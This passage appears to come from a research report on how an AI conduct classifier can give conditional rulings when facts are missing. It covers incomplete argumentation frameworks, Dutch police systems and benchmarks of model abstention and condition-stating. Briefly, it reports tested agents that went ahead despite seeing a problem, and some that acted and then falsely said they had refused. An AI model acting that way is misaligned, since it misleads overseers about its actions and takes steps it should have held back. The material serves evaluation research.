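Near-certain conditions, such as the contract being genuine or the retailer existing, cause a different problem. A classifier could attach dozens of them to any verdict. Each is true and checkable, but a long list hides the one or two worth a search. The classifier needs a way to find the facts its verdict actually depends on.

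### Justification, stability and relevance

The Dutch police developed such a method for fraud complaints. They receive tens of thousands of complaints about online trade every year, many of them missing important details. Odekerken's doctoral thesis, *Arguing with incomplete information* (2024), was written with the police's AI laboratory. It aimed to build systems that show their reasoning and can abstain, because a wrong decision may take an honest web shop offline.

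Her short article in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI*, edited by Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues (2023), explains the idea using the example of Tom, who paid for a tuba that never arrived. He asks the police whether he has been scammed. People in his position often have been, so the argument for a scam holds given what the officer knows so far. But a failure at the postal company would defeat that argument, and the officer does not yet know whether there was one, so she asks questions instead of answering.

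Computational argumentation, the field Odekerken draws on, represents such a case as a set of arguments and a record of which arguments attack which. A procedure then sorts them. Odekerken prefers a cautious one, the grounded semantics:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers are all rejected, and repeat from step 2 until nothing changes.
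4. Leave the remaining arguments undecided.

To represent missing knowledge, the framework divides both arguments and attacks into certain and uncertain ones, so it has four parts instead of two. A completion is a version of the case in which each uncertain element is either present or absent. An example in *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks*, by Odekerken, Borg and Bex, has two uncertain arguments, one uncertain attack and eight completions.

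Three definitions build on this:

- **Justification** is the status of an argument (accepted, rejected or undecided) on the information available now.
- **Stability** means that the argument has the same status in every completion, so that no further information of the listed kinds could change it.
- **Relevance** picks out the uncertain elements worth investigating. Take any way of settling some uncertain elements that makes the status stable, and from which nobody could drop an element without losing stability. An element is relevant if it belongs to at least one such minimal set.

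Odekerken combines the three into a loop in her article for the previous volume of the handbook, edited by Castagna, Mumford and colleagues (2022). The system gives provisional advice based on the information it has and checks whether the advice is stable. If it is not, the system shows a human analyst which uncertainties are relevant, adds the analyst's findings and starts again. The loop ends when the advice is stable or the analyst decides to stop.

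Stability applies the earlier separability test to missing facts instead of open issues. Justification adds a provisional verdict, which three-valued logic lacks. Such a verdict is useful as long as nobody mistakes it for a final one. In three-valued logic, Tom's case would be "unknown", while Odekerken's system would report a probable scam that further facts could overturn.

### A case with two unknown facts

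Suppose the rule on the invoice has an exception under which an order to hold the money lapses when the supplier pays its tax debt. The purchasing agent does not know whether the authority has issued an order or whether the supplier has paid.

The case has three arguments. The certain one is that the retailer must pay, because the invoice is due. An order, if one exists, attacks that argument. Payment of the debt, if it has happened, attacks the argument from the order. With two uncertain arguments there are four completions:

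| Has the authority issued an order? | Has the supplier paid its tax debt? | Must the retailer pay the invoice? |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |

On what the agent knows now, the retailer must pay, because no confirmed argument attacks the duty to pay. That verdict is not stable, since the third row reverses it. Both unknown facts are relevant, and the minimal sets show how:

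- The retailer must pay if there is no order. It must also pay if the supplier has paid its debt. Either fact is enough by itself.
- The retailer may withhold if there is an order and the supplier has not paid its debt. Both facts are necessary.

Each minimal set can serve as the condition of a ruling. The classifier can rule that the retailer may withhold payment of the invoice if the authority has issued an order and the supplier still owes the tax, and must pay otherwise. A ruling conditioned only on the order would be wrong in the last row. Because a missing condition makes a conditional ruling false, the classifier has to find the relevant facts before it words the ruling.

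The classifier should neither ask about nor mention other unknown facts that don't affect the ruling. For example, the agent may not know whether the supplier's last delivery was late, but under these rules lateness changes none of the four rows.

Now suppose the agent learns that the supplier has paid its debt. Only the second and fourth rows remain, and the retailer must pay in both. The verdict therefore needs no condition, even though nobody knows whether an order exists. "The retailer must pay if there is no order" would still be true, but it would suggest that an order could change the result, and the agent might waste a day looking for one.

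Even when two facts are both relevant, the agent may need fewer searches if it looks for one of them first. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an order and, independently, a 30% chance that the supplier has paid. If the agent looks for the order first, it has an 80% chance of finding none and stopping, so it needs 1.2 searches on average. If it starts with the debt, it has only a 30% chance of stopping early, so it needs 1.7. A classifier with rough probabilities could list the conditions in the sequence the agent should check them.

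The facts found this way still have to pass the tests for a useful condition. A relevant fact may be very unlikely or impossible to check in time. It may also really be a question about what the rule is. For example, the framework can represent an unsettled norm as an uncertain attack. The argument from the press report certainly exists, but it is unclear whether it defeats the usual reasons for keeping a supplier. The method would correctly identify this attack as relevant, but would not show that the agent has no way to resolve it.

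### Facts that every route requires

A fact can be relevant even if it matters on only one of several routes to a stable verdict. *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* (Xiong and Zhang, 2025) introduced a stricter notion, strong relevance, for elements that must be settled in a particular way on every route. If adding an element is strongly relevant to a result, that result cannot be secured without the element, however the rest is settled.

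In the invoice case, an order and an unpaid debt are both strongly relevant to permission, because the retailer may withhold only if both are present. Neither fact is strongly relevant to the opposite verdict, that the retailer may not withhold, because either the absence of an order or payment of the debt is enough to establish it.

In a conditional ruling, strongly relevant facts are joined by "and", because each has to appear in any condition that guarantees the verdict. The others belong to alternatives joined by "or", and the classifier can choose the alternative that is easiest to check. An agent short of time should check the strongly relevant facts first, since a single unfavourable answer means the verdict can't be guaranteed and the remaining facts needn't be checked.

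Xiong and Zhang proved their results for the question of whether a given set of arguments is acceptable as a whole. The invoice case raises a slightly different question, the status of a single argument, which those results don't cover. Xiong and Zhang see no obstacle to applying strong relevance to single arguments, and their preliminary results suggest that it would tend to be easier to compute there than ordinary relevance.

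### The cost of checking

As with open issues, each further unknown fact doubles the number of checks, and thirty yes-or-no facts have more than a billion combinations. Researchers have worked out how far clever algorithms can avoid this growth, both for abstract arguments and for ASPIC+, a framework that builds arguments from explicit rules. Under the grounded semantics the results are:

| Task | Abstract arguments | Rule-based arguments (ASPIC+) |
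|---|---|---|
| Justification | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Stability | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Relevance | NP-complete | NP^NP-complete |

Polynomial time means the work grows moderately with the size of the case. For a coNP-complete problem, a single counterexample shows that the answer is no, but nobody knows a method that always confirms a yes quickly. A verdict is stable only if no combination of facts reverses it, so finding one that does proves it unstable. Relevance in rule-based cases is harder still, because the algorithm searches for a way of settling some facts and must run another search to test stability for each candidate.

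These results describe the worst case. However, in *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*, Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues built exact algorithms for both tasks and found them fast enough on real-world data for online use.

An earlier algorithm for stability uses an approximation to run in polynomial time. It sometimes reports a stable verdict as unstable, but never the reverse. The system may therefore ask an unnecessary question, but it never presents an open verdict as final. A classifier that has to approximate should err in the same direction, because an unnecessary condition requires a search, while a missing one can lead to a forbidden act.

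A classifier based on a language model has no list of arguments to run these algorithms on. It could imitate the method by ruling on the same plan under each combination of assumptions about the unknown facts and comparing the verdicts. However, one wrong verdict can make an irrelevant fact look relevant or hide a real condition.

### Use by the Dutch police

In 2023 Odekerken described four police applications. The most advanced, an inquiry system for victims of online trade fraud, had gone live on the police website in September 2019, and hundreds of people had used it every day since. A citizen describes what happened in ordinary language, and software picks out the facts it can recognise. The system has 43 rules, 30 facts that it can ask about and seven conclusions to settle. It asks about one relevant fact at a time, in an order of priority that police experts set in advance, until all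 seven conclusions are stable and the conversation ends.

The second application, still in development at the time, helps analysts decide whether a web shop is fraudulent. No legal rule defines when a shop is fraudulent, so the system compares it with earlier ones. It shows which warning signs, such as a fake trustmark logo, are certainly present and which are only possible, and marks the facts an analyst should investigate. The third, a search tool for choosing among more than 600 types of crime, was a proof of concept.

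The fourth was too, and it comes closest to a conditional ruling for an agent. It is a to-do list for police officers in which each possible action depends on rules. The list shows an action as definite if the conclusion in its favour is stable. If a relevant fact is missing, the list shows the action as preliminary, and it may become definite once the officer answers a question. A conduct classifier could mark the steps of an agent's plan in the same way. In the supplier case, stopping orders under the contract would be definite as far as the contract goes, and withholding the invoice would be preliminary until the agent has found the order and checked the debt.

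By 2023 the fraud system had been in daily use for about four years, which is good evidence that the method works at scale and that ordinary people can answer its questions. Usage figures do not measure how often the advice is right, however. The system also covers a narrow subject, with a few dozen rules that specialists wrote by hand. For the to-do list, Odekerken called it an open challenge to let police experts maintain the rules without help from a specialist in argumentation.

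A verdict is stable only with respect to the unknowns on the list. If the list omits a court's power to suspend an order, the system will call a verdict final even though a suspension would reverse it. The Commissioner's letter to the Hacon family had the related problem of an open-ended list, since it introduced the seven matters with the words "including but not limited to". No set of answers could have made a ruling stable, and the family could not have known when it had supplied enough. A classifier that gives a conditional ruling should therefore list the unknown facts it tested, including those that made no difference, so that an agent that discovers a fact not on the list can tell that it has to ask again.

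## Whether language models leave open what they should

To give a partial ruling, a language model has to split a plan into issues, identify which ones it cannot settle, and say so in its reply. Researchers have tested these skills separately, mostly on questions that a model should leave open as a whole. Models often fail these tests, and many of the failures come at the last step, when a model identifies a question as open but answers it anyway.

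### Choosing a side when the evidence conflicts

In the supplier case, the norm on press accusations is disputed and a fact about the invoice is missing. A classifier could have separate labels for conflicting support and missing information, but they help only if the classifier uses them.

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested whether language models leave factual claims open when they should. Each model received a claim with the evidence about it and chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, or not enough information. The 285 claims came from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking data set whose claims people had labelled with the same four verdicts. Of the 285, 150 had conflicting evidence, 35 had too little, and 100 were clearly supported or refuted. Xu supplied the annotators' evidence, so a failed search could not explain a wrong verdict.

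A panel of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini) ruled by majority vote that 28 of the 150 conflicting claims (18.7%) were "supported" or "refuted". Xu calls this error a cherry-pick override. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged N-95 use by patients with lung disease. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%.

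Four newer models, each judging alone, made the error more often:

| Judge | Took a side on conflicting claims | Took a side on claims without enough evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% |

The second column rests on only 35 claims, but it suggests that the models underuse both open verdicts.

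These rates came from a prompt that encouraged the "conflicting" label. It included descriptions of four situations that call for the label, an instruction not to reduce such cases to "refuted", and three worked examples. With a neutral prompt that only briefly defined the four labels, the same judges took a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. A conduct classifier's prompt should therefore define its open verdicts at length.

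Some of these verdicts may be defensible, however. Xu asked two people to label 20 claims under the same written rubric. One marked three claims as conflicting, and the other marked two others. Xu did not complete a larger human check, so the percentages measure disagreement with the data set's labels.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A judge may take a side because it misread the evidence, or despite detecting the conflict in it. To tell which, Xu showed each judge the same claim and evidence again in a fresh context, without its earlier verdict. Xu asked only whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and required the judge to quote a passage for each.

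GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. On claims where the same judges had correctly taken a side, they reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time. The other two judges failed a validity test Xu had set in advance, because they often missed conflicts in cases they had themselves labelled conflicting. The question also directs attention to the conflict, so the answers do not prove that the judges had detected it when they first ruled.

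Asking a fresh question of this kind takes little compute and could serve as a safeguard for a conduct classifier. For these two judges, it would have flagged almost two-thirds of the one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims, but also about one in ten of the correct verdicts on one-sided claims.

Earlier tests found a similar gap when information was missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 data sets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Their written reasoning often expressed doubt, but their final answers were definite. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current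 ones. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models detected internally whether a problem was solvable but failed to abstain when it wasn't.

Training can narrow the gap between detecting that information is missing and declining to answer. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained a Qwen3 reasoning model with ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with missing premises. Abstention on such questions rose from 21.1% to 63.6%. But the model detected the missing information in 77.8% of them, so it answered at least 14% of the questions despite detecting the problem.

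Gu and colleagues then trained models to write whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it. A model that wrote "unanswerable" had to stop reasoning and abstain. The training rewarded correct abstentions and penalized abstaining on answerable questions. Afterward, models that detected missing information abstained almost every time.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, report that small models abstained less reliably than the people in a comparison study. Yet the models needed at most about a quarter of their written reasoning to identify what was missing from the task. Rewarding them for stopping at that point improved abstention by 14.7% on average.

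Neither method directly suits partial rulings. If a model receives the supplier case as one question and finds that the order is missing, its training leads it to stop there, and the agent never gets the answer on the contract. The classifier would have to send the model each issue as a separate question.

The benchmarks also give no extra credit for a partial ruling. Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply that answers only part of a question as an abstention, so a careful partial answer scores the same as a bare "I don't know". *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used 8,220 prompts from their benchmark to test a model trained to output the exact words "I don't know". The benchmark still classed questions only as answerable or unanswerable.

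### Remedies and their cost

Xu tried several ways to stop the panel from taking sides. The simplest was to offer the right label. With only "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information" available, the panel took a side on 88.7% of the conflicting claims, and adding "conflicting" cut this to 18.7%. The other remedies started from there:

| Rule for the panel | Took a side on conflicting claims | Correct on one-sided claims |
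|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 18.7% | 78% |
| "Conflicting" if any member votes for it | 10.0% | 67% |
| No ruling for a side below 90% average confidence | 10.7% | 65% |
| Veto if a separate check finds mixed evidence on part of the claim | 10.0% | 65% |
| The same veto, plus an 85% confidence threshold | 8.7% | 64% |

Each remedy removed about half of the errors and lost roughly one correct verdict for every error it prevented. Where conflicts are rare, the remedies would lose more correct verdicts per error prevented. AVeriTeC's development set has 427 one-sided claims and 38 conflicting ones. If the rates stayed the same, letting any member force a "conflicting" verdict would prevent about three errors there and lose about 47 correct verdicts. This could still be worthwhile if wrongly permitting something did far more harm than leaving the question open.

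No confidence threshold that Xu tested removed these errors without also removing correct verdicts, because the panel was often confident when it wrongly took a side. Its average confidence was at least 90% in 16 of the 28 errors. When a rule based on how the members' votes split was used instead, 25% of the verdicts for a side that it let through were wrong, compared with 21% under the 90% threshold. But in 13 of the 27 errors with a complete set of votes, one member had correctly chosen an open verdict and the other two had outvoted it.

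### Telling checks from judgments

The IRS decides in advance which questions belong on its no-rule list. A conduct classifier that applies rules written by others may have to sort the conditions in those rules itself, for every new plan. Some conditions need only a fixed check, such as whether a firm kept its logs for 24 months. Others need judgment, such as whether a disclosure is adequate. A program can't settle these conditions, though a judge may still reach a firm verdict on them.

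Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked whether models can do this sorting, an ability he calls self-decidability. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B labelled 832 conditions from six collections as checkable or needing judgment. The collections included the EU AI Act, guidance from the US financial regulator FINRA and the rules of a working credit agent. Including variations in wording, the study used about 22,000 model calls.

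Rhodes measured agreement between each pair of models with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two models agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned its labels at random in its usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

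GPT-4o labeled 41 of 231 conditions from the AI Act and FINRA as checkable, while Llama labeled 145. Both labeled 39 conditions as checkable and 84 as needing judgment, so they agreed on 53.2% of the conditions. Agreement expected by chance is 41.8%, which gives a kappa of about 0.20. Since Llama's list includes nearly all of GPT-4o's, the models differ mainly in how strict a threshold they apply for calling a condition checkable.

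Across all pairs, kappa was between 0.20 and 0.50 on this regulatory text. On clear cases, such as instructions written so that a program could check them, it was between 0.92 and 0.99. A developer who tests a classifier only on clear examples would therefore miss the problem.

Errors in the two directions have different consequences. Over-claiming means calling a condition checkable by a program when it needs judgment. For instance, a firm might have to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare the dates, but if it also has to determine what is material, it may pass every disclosure that mentions a conflict. Under-claiming, the reverse error, wastes a model call on comparing two dates.

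On regulatory text, GPT-4o over-claimed on 1% of the conditions that needed judgment, while Llama did so on 37%. On the credit agent's rules, however, GPT-4o had the highest rate of the four models, 71%, and Opus had the lowest, 29%. Rhodes's explanation is that these rules look mechanical because they name data fields such as "customer_consent_logged". A developer cannot rely on picking the model that was most cautious on one set of rules, since it may be the least cautious on the next.

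More detailed instructions made the models agree more often, but their agreement was not a reliable sign that they were right. Given a decision procedure and eight worked examples, the models became unanimous on 71 regulatory conditions they had previously disagreed about. They were right on 57.7% of these, whereas labelling all 71 checkable would have been right on 74.6%. With a different set of equally correct examples, the answers they newly agreed on were right 75.9% of the time, though for a partly different group of conditions.

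### The COVER procedure

Rhodes's remedy, called COVER, relies on testing a program instead of on a model's opinion of whether a program would work:

1. Several models label the condition. Conditions that all of them call checkable go first.
2. A model writes a check for the condition, consisting of named facts to read from the record and a rule in code that combines them.
3. The procedure rejects a check that merely passes the whole question back to a model as a single fact.
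4. It confirms that the facts come from fields the agent cannot write, and that changing a fact can change the result.
5. It rewords the record without changing its meaning and confirms that the result stays the same.
6. A condition whose check passes is settled by code from then on, and every other condition goes to a judge.

In the supplier case, the requirement about fields means that a check for an order to hold the invoice money should read the tax authority's notice in a system the purchasing agent can't edit. If it reads a note the agent wrote, it only compares the agent's claim with the agent's own record.

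Rhodes tested COVER on 73 conditions from the credit agent's rules, 49 of which were truly checkable. Unanimous agreement among the models accepted 41 conditions, seven of them wrongly. COVER accepted 20, three of them wrongly. Precision, the share of accepted conditions that are truly checkable, rose only from 83% to 85%. Coverage, the share of checkable conditions accepted, fell from 69% to 35%. Rhodes acknowledges that COVER missed its target of beating unanimity's precision while saving a comparable number of judge calls. COVER did reject five of the seven conditions that the models had wrongly agreed on, but with such small numbers this is weak evidence in its favor.

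A passing check can also be incomplete. One of the agent's rules had three requirements, and the program written for it tested only one. COVER cannot detect this without asking a judge again.

The findings on sorting also have limits. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and the provider has since retired the version of Claude Sonnet used. Another model assigned the reference labels for the regulatory text, so the error rates there partly measure disagreement with that model. Kappa avoids this problem because it is calculated without reference labels.

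Rhodes also compared the models with one person's labels on 53 whole FINRA rules. Kappa was again low (0.34 to 0.48), but this time every model mainly under-claimed. A reasoning model added later over-claimed on 92% of the credit agent's judgment conditions, but it was a small open-weight model (14 billion parameters), and stronger recent models may sort conditions better.

### When none of the listed authorities fits

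*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested the most recent models in this group of studies on CaseHOLD, a data set of passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the model has to choose which of five holdings the court attributed to that case. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the holdings fits, and made it the correct answer in 1,670 of the 5,314 items by replacing the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

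Six generative models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, while GPT-6 Luna chose a holding in 67% and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81%. Demir ran these mostly small, inexpensive models at low reasoning settings, so the results do not show how the strongest models would do.

Demir also tested four decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, wrongly chose a holding in 30.1% of the items without a correct one. But it also abstained on 26.2% of the items that did have a correct holding, compared with 4.2% for Gemini. Jev picked a wrong holding more often than Gemini when the right one was available, so the two had similar overall rates of wrong holdings. Demir's figures imply about 18% of all 5,314 items for Jev and about 19% for Gemini.

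Requiring two models to agree worked better. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if the decision model pplx-decider gave the same one, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of items. The share of items sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. A conduct classifier could likewise compare two different models' answers on each issue and leave open the issues on which they disagree. It would still miss errors that both models make. In one of Demir's examples, all six generative models chose the same wrong holding.

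### Agents that stop too late

The agent that receives a ruling also has to recognise when to stop. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models as tool-using agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should complete one and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. For example, a file's metadata may give the year of a policy as 2024 while the official registry gives 2025. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always refuses scores zero.

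Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and held back on 59.1% of the tasks they should not have completed. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with an average of 28% of pairs correct, compared with 67% when the agent lacked a necessary tool. This fits Xu's finding that models take sides on mixed evidence, and suggests that they would leave an issue open less reliably when a norm is unsettled than when a record is missing.

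In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, the agent had already seen the problem in 74% of the failures and went ahead anyway. Sometimes the agent stopped too late, as when seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it carried out the action or delivered the result and then said it had refused.

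An agent should therefore request a ruling before its first irreversible step, and a separate program should block any step that depends on an open issue. The evidence for this is indirect, because the benchmark does not test whether an agent can complete the safe part of a task and leave the rest. Another limitation is that software generated the tasks, although three human reviewers each rated at least 94% of a sample as well designed.

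### One verdict or several

No published test seems to have compared issue-by-issue rulings with single verdicts on the same legal plans. The closest comparisons are in grading and fact-checking, and their results are mixed.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judging the criteria in a grading rubric one at a time with judging them all at once. On RiceChem, a set of chemistry answers, three models were 76% to 79% accurate when they judged the criteria separately. Judging them together changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +2.2 percentage points, which was within the margin of error. A classifier that rules on several issues in one query may therefore lose little accuracy. But the paper scored both methods on their verdicts for each criterion, so the comparison does not show whether either leads to a better overall verdict.

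*Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on its own legal models, is more favourable to splitting an assessment into parts. A judge that gave each answer one overall score agreed only weakly with four legal experts (a correlation of about 0.35). Scoring against separate criteria drawn from a model answer closed most of the gap. A conduct classifier has no model answer, so the benefit may not carry over.

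Splitting a claim into parts can make rulings less accurate. In one version that Xu tested, a model ruled on each part separately and a strict rule combined the results. Accuracy on one-sided claims fell to 39%, compared with 78% for the panel's direct verdicts. The rule ignored how much each part mattered, so mixed evidence on a minor point could leave the whole claim open. Strict combination is more appropriate for legal rules, which often require every condition to hold. But if the classifier lists issues that the rules don't require, any of them could lead to an unnecessary blank.

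In a milder version, each judge had to list the evidence on both sides before giving a single verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra then took a side on 18% of the conflicting claims instead of 29%. But it also labelled 20% of the one-sided claims as conflicting, up from 9%. In this sample, it avoided 17 one-sided verdicts and added 11 false conflicts. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b avoided 14 and added none, while Mistral Small 4 did not clearly improve.

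The best-supported design is to ask for a verdict on each issue, with explicit labels for conflicting support and missing information, and to ask separately for an overall verdict. If the issue verdicts support permission but the overall verdict is "forbidden", the classifier has probably missed or misjudged an issue, and it should withhold permission until it identifies the mistake.

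## Whether language models state the conditions of their answers

A conditional ruling requires more of a language model than abstention does, because the model has to find the condition the request leaves open, state it, and give a verdict that follows from it. Researchers have tested this skill since 2021, mostly with questions about eligibility for benefits and scholarships.

### The ConditionalQA test

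*Conditional QA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021) introduced ConditionalQA, a set of 3,427 questions about UK government web pages. A model receives one page, a description of a person's situation and a question. It must give every answer that could still be correct, along with any conditions for that answer that the description leaves open. The question writers saw only the page's table of contents and opening section, so they often left out facts that the full rules require, just as an agent would if it described its plan without knowing the rules.

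In one example, Ann's husband has died of cancer and she asks whether she can get a Funeral Expenses Payment. Under the rules on the page, she must have had a close enough relationship to the deceased, which her marriage satisfies, and she must be arranging a funeral in the UK. She has not said where the funeral will take place. The reference reply is yes if she is arranging a funeral in the UK, and no if another close relative of the deceased is in work. Both conditions could be true, and the reply would then contradict itself. A safer ruling would be yes only if the funeral is in the UK and no other close relative is in work.

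The scoring multiplies two numbers for each answer:

score = (1 if the answer matches the reference, otherwise 0) × F1 of its conditions

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

P is the share of the model's stated conditions that appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference conditions that the model states. If an answer needs no conditions and the model states none, F1 is 1. The question's score is the average over its reference answers, with a penalty for giving too many answers.

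If a model tells Ann "yes, if you are arranging a funeral in the UK" and omits the second answer, it scores one half. If it also adds one unnecessary condition, the precision of its conditions falls to one half, their F1 to two-thirds and the score to one third. A "yes" with no conditions scores one half when only answers are graded, and zero when conditions are graded too.

The best model of 2021 stated no conditions, yet it scored 44.4% for answers alone and 35.0% for answers and conditions together. About three-quarters of the answerable questions have no open condition, so a model that never states one gets full credit for its conditions on those questions. When Sun and colleagues made two other models more likely to state conditions, the models' scores rose slightly on questions with open conditions, but false conditions on other questions lowered their overall scores. A developer who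 chose a conduct classifier by its overall score on such a test could pick one that never gives a conditional ruling.

The best model scored 4.7% on the questions with open conditions. People scored 73.3% on a sample of all the questions but only 48.3% on the conditional questions in that sample, so human readers also often listed different conditions from the reference answers.

### Finding conditions and combining them

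*Chain of Condition* (Lin, Lai and Feng, 2024) used a prompting method in which a model first listed the conditions on the page and marked which ones were joined by "and" or "or". The model then checked each condition against the person's description and labelled it satisfied, contradicted or not mentioned. Finally, a short Python program worked out which of the unmentioned conditions still mattered.

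For example, a childbirth benefit may require the applicant's partner either to be the child's biological father or to have lived with her for at least three years. If he is the father, the program drops the question of how long they have lived together. The program uses the three-valued logic described earlier, with "not mentioned" as the unknown value.

With this method, GPT-3.5 scored 52.9% on ConditionalQA with conditions, compared with 35.9% when it did all the steps in a single prompt. It scored 36.7% when it kept the separate steps but did the final logic itself, so much of the gain came from having a program do the logic. GPT-4 scored 56.9% with the full method.

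These figures overstate the models' ability, because Lin and colleagues gave them only the sections containing the evidence that human annotators had marked. On questions with open conditions, GPT-3.5 still scored 56.0% for answers alone and 18.9% with conditions. It also did much worse on complicated rules, with the F1 of its conditions falling from 84.5% for questions with at most one condition to 31.6% for those with three or more.

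*MDCR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made the task harder by using two to five scholarship or job pages at once. A typical question is how many of the scholarships a student could receive. The model has to give the number and every set of unmentioned conditions that would make it possible. Without worked examples, GPT-4o gave the right short answer 76.4% of the time, but its F1 for complete sets of conditions was 46.8%.

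Chen and colleagues then examined 100 questions answered by GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Three errors were most common in the conditions, and one reply could contain several:

| Error | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a condition that the answer needs | 62% | 38% |
| Listing a condition that the person already meets | 27% | 9% |
| Listing a condition for a scholarship or job the person cannot get | 30% | 31% |

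The help consisted of the correct list of conditions, information on which ones the person met, and an explanation of how conditions on different pages were related. It reduced the first two errors but not the third error, which makes a reply inconsistent. A conduct classifier would make this third error if it ruled that a plan was forbidden whatever the facts and then told the agent to search for an order that would permit it.

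### Scores for models of 2026

Scores for newer models are harder to find. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, tested three models on 285 ConditionalQA questions, with the full page supplied each time. If missing replies count as zero, the scores are:

| Model | Answers alone | Answers with conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.6% | 34.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 47.9% | 35.3% |
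| Gemma 4 31B | 47.2% | 34.6% |

Newer models score higher than those of 2021 on answers alone but not on answers with conditions, though the comparison is unfair to the newer models. The 2021 models were trained on ConditionalQA's own questions and could learn how its annotators worded answers and chose conditions. Xiao and Cai gave general-purpose models a single query, and exact matching gives no credit for a correct answer in different words. The three newer models are also relatively small, so their scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models can do.

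Only 63 of the 285 questions, or 22.1%, have open conditions, so a model that never stated a condition could lose at most 22.1 points when scoring includes conditions. Haiku lost 24.0 points, so it must have attached conditions to some answers that needed none. This result does not depend on comparing years. Deleting every condition from Haiku's replies would have raised its score to at least 36.5%.

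Haiku would therefore still have scored higher on this test by stating no conditions, as the models of 2021 would have. This is partly because a model gets no credit for an unconditional answer if it adds even one condition. For an agent, though, leaving out a condition is usually a worse error than adding an unnecessary one.

### Errors in the tests

Xiao and Cai ran these models as part of an audit of nine benchmarks on applying written policies to cases. They found errors in the reference answers, the information supplied to the models and the scoring programs.

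One ConditionalQA question asks whether an employer that announces 25 redundancies without a full consultation may go without one, and the reference answer is "yes" with no conditions. According to the source page, employers should always consult, and redundancies without consultation will almost certainly be unfair. The audit does not change the answer to "no", because the employer may have consulted in part and the case omits facts about timing and the workplace. A model that made its answer depend on those facts would lose credit, even though they affect the correct answer.

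In another benchmark, PolicyGuardBench, models judge whether a web agent's recorded actions violated a policy. Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of records with identical inputs but different labels. In one case, the policy requires the user's confirmation before the agent clicks a certain link when the risk is high. Two records list the same 18 actions, but one is labeled "violation" and the other "no violation". The written summaries may have lost the fact that distinguished the cases, or one label may be wrong. If the fact is missing, the right reply is a conditional ruling, which the benchmark does not accept.

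A pair of records in ShARC, an older set of questions about eligibility rules, shows the same problem with clarifying questions. A student in Minnesota asks whether she qualifies for a programme for Native Americans and does not state her ancestry. One reference answer is "No" and the other asks whether she is Native American. The answers differ because of an annotation that the model never receives.

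ConditionalQA's scoring program has a different fault. It leaves questions out of the average if the model submits no reply. A file with 284 correct answers scores 100% if the 285th is missing, but 99.6% if it is wrong. GPT-6 Luna failed to return a valid reply to 24 questions and Gemma to 53. Counting these as zero lowered Luna's score for answers alone from 52.3% to 47.9%, and Gemma's from 58.0% to 47.2%.

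The scoring fault affects earlier scores only when replies are missing. When Xiao and Cai rescored eight complete sets of predictions from a 2024 study of ConditionalQA, no score changed. The effect of wrong reference answers is unknown, because the audit examined 41 selected ConditionalQA questions, with help from models and without legal experts. Such errors are unlikely to explain the gap of almost 40 points between people and models in 2021, since both were scored against the same kind of reference answers. But they could easily change the ranking of the three 2026 models, whose scores with conditions are less than one point apart.

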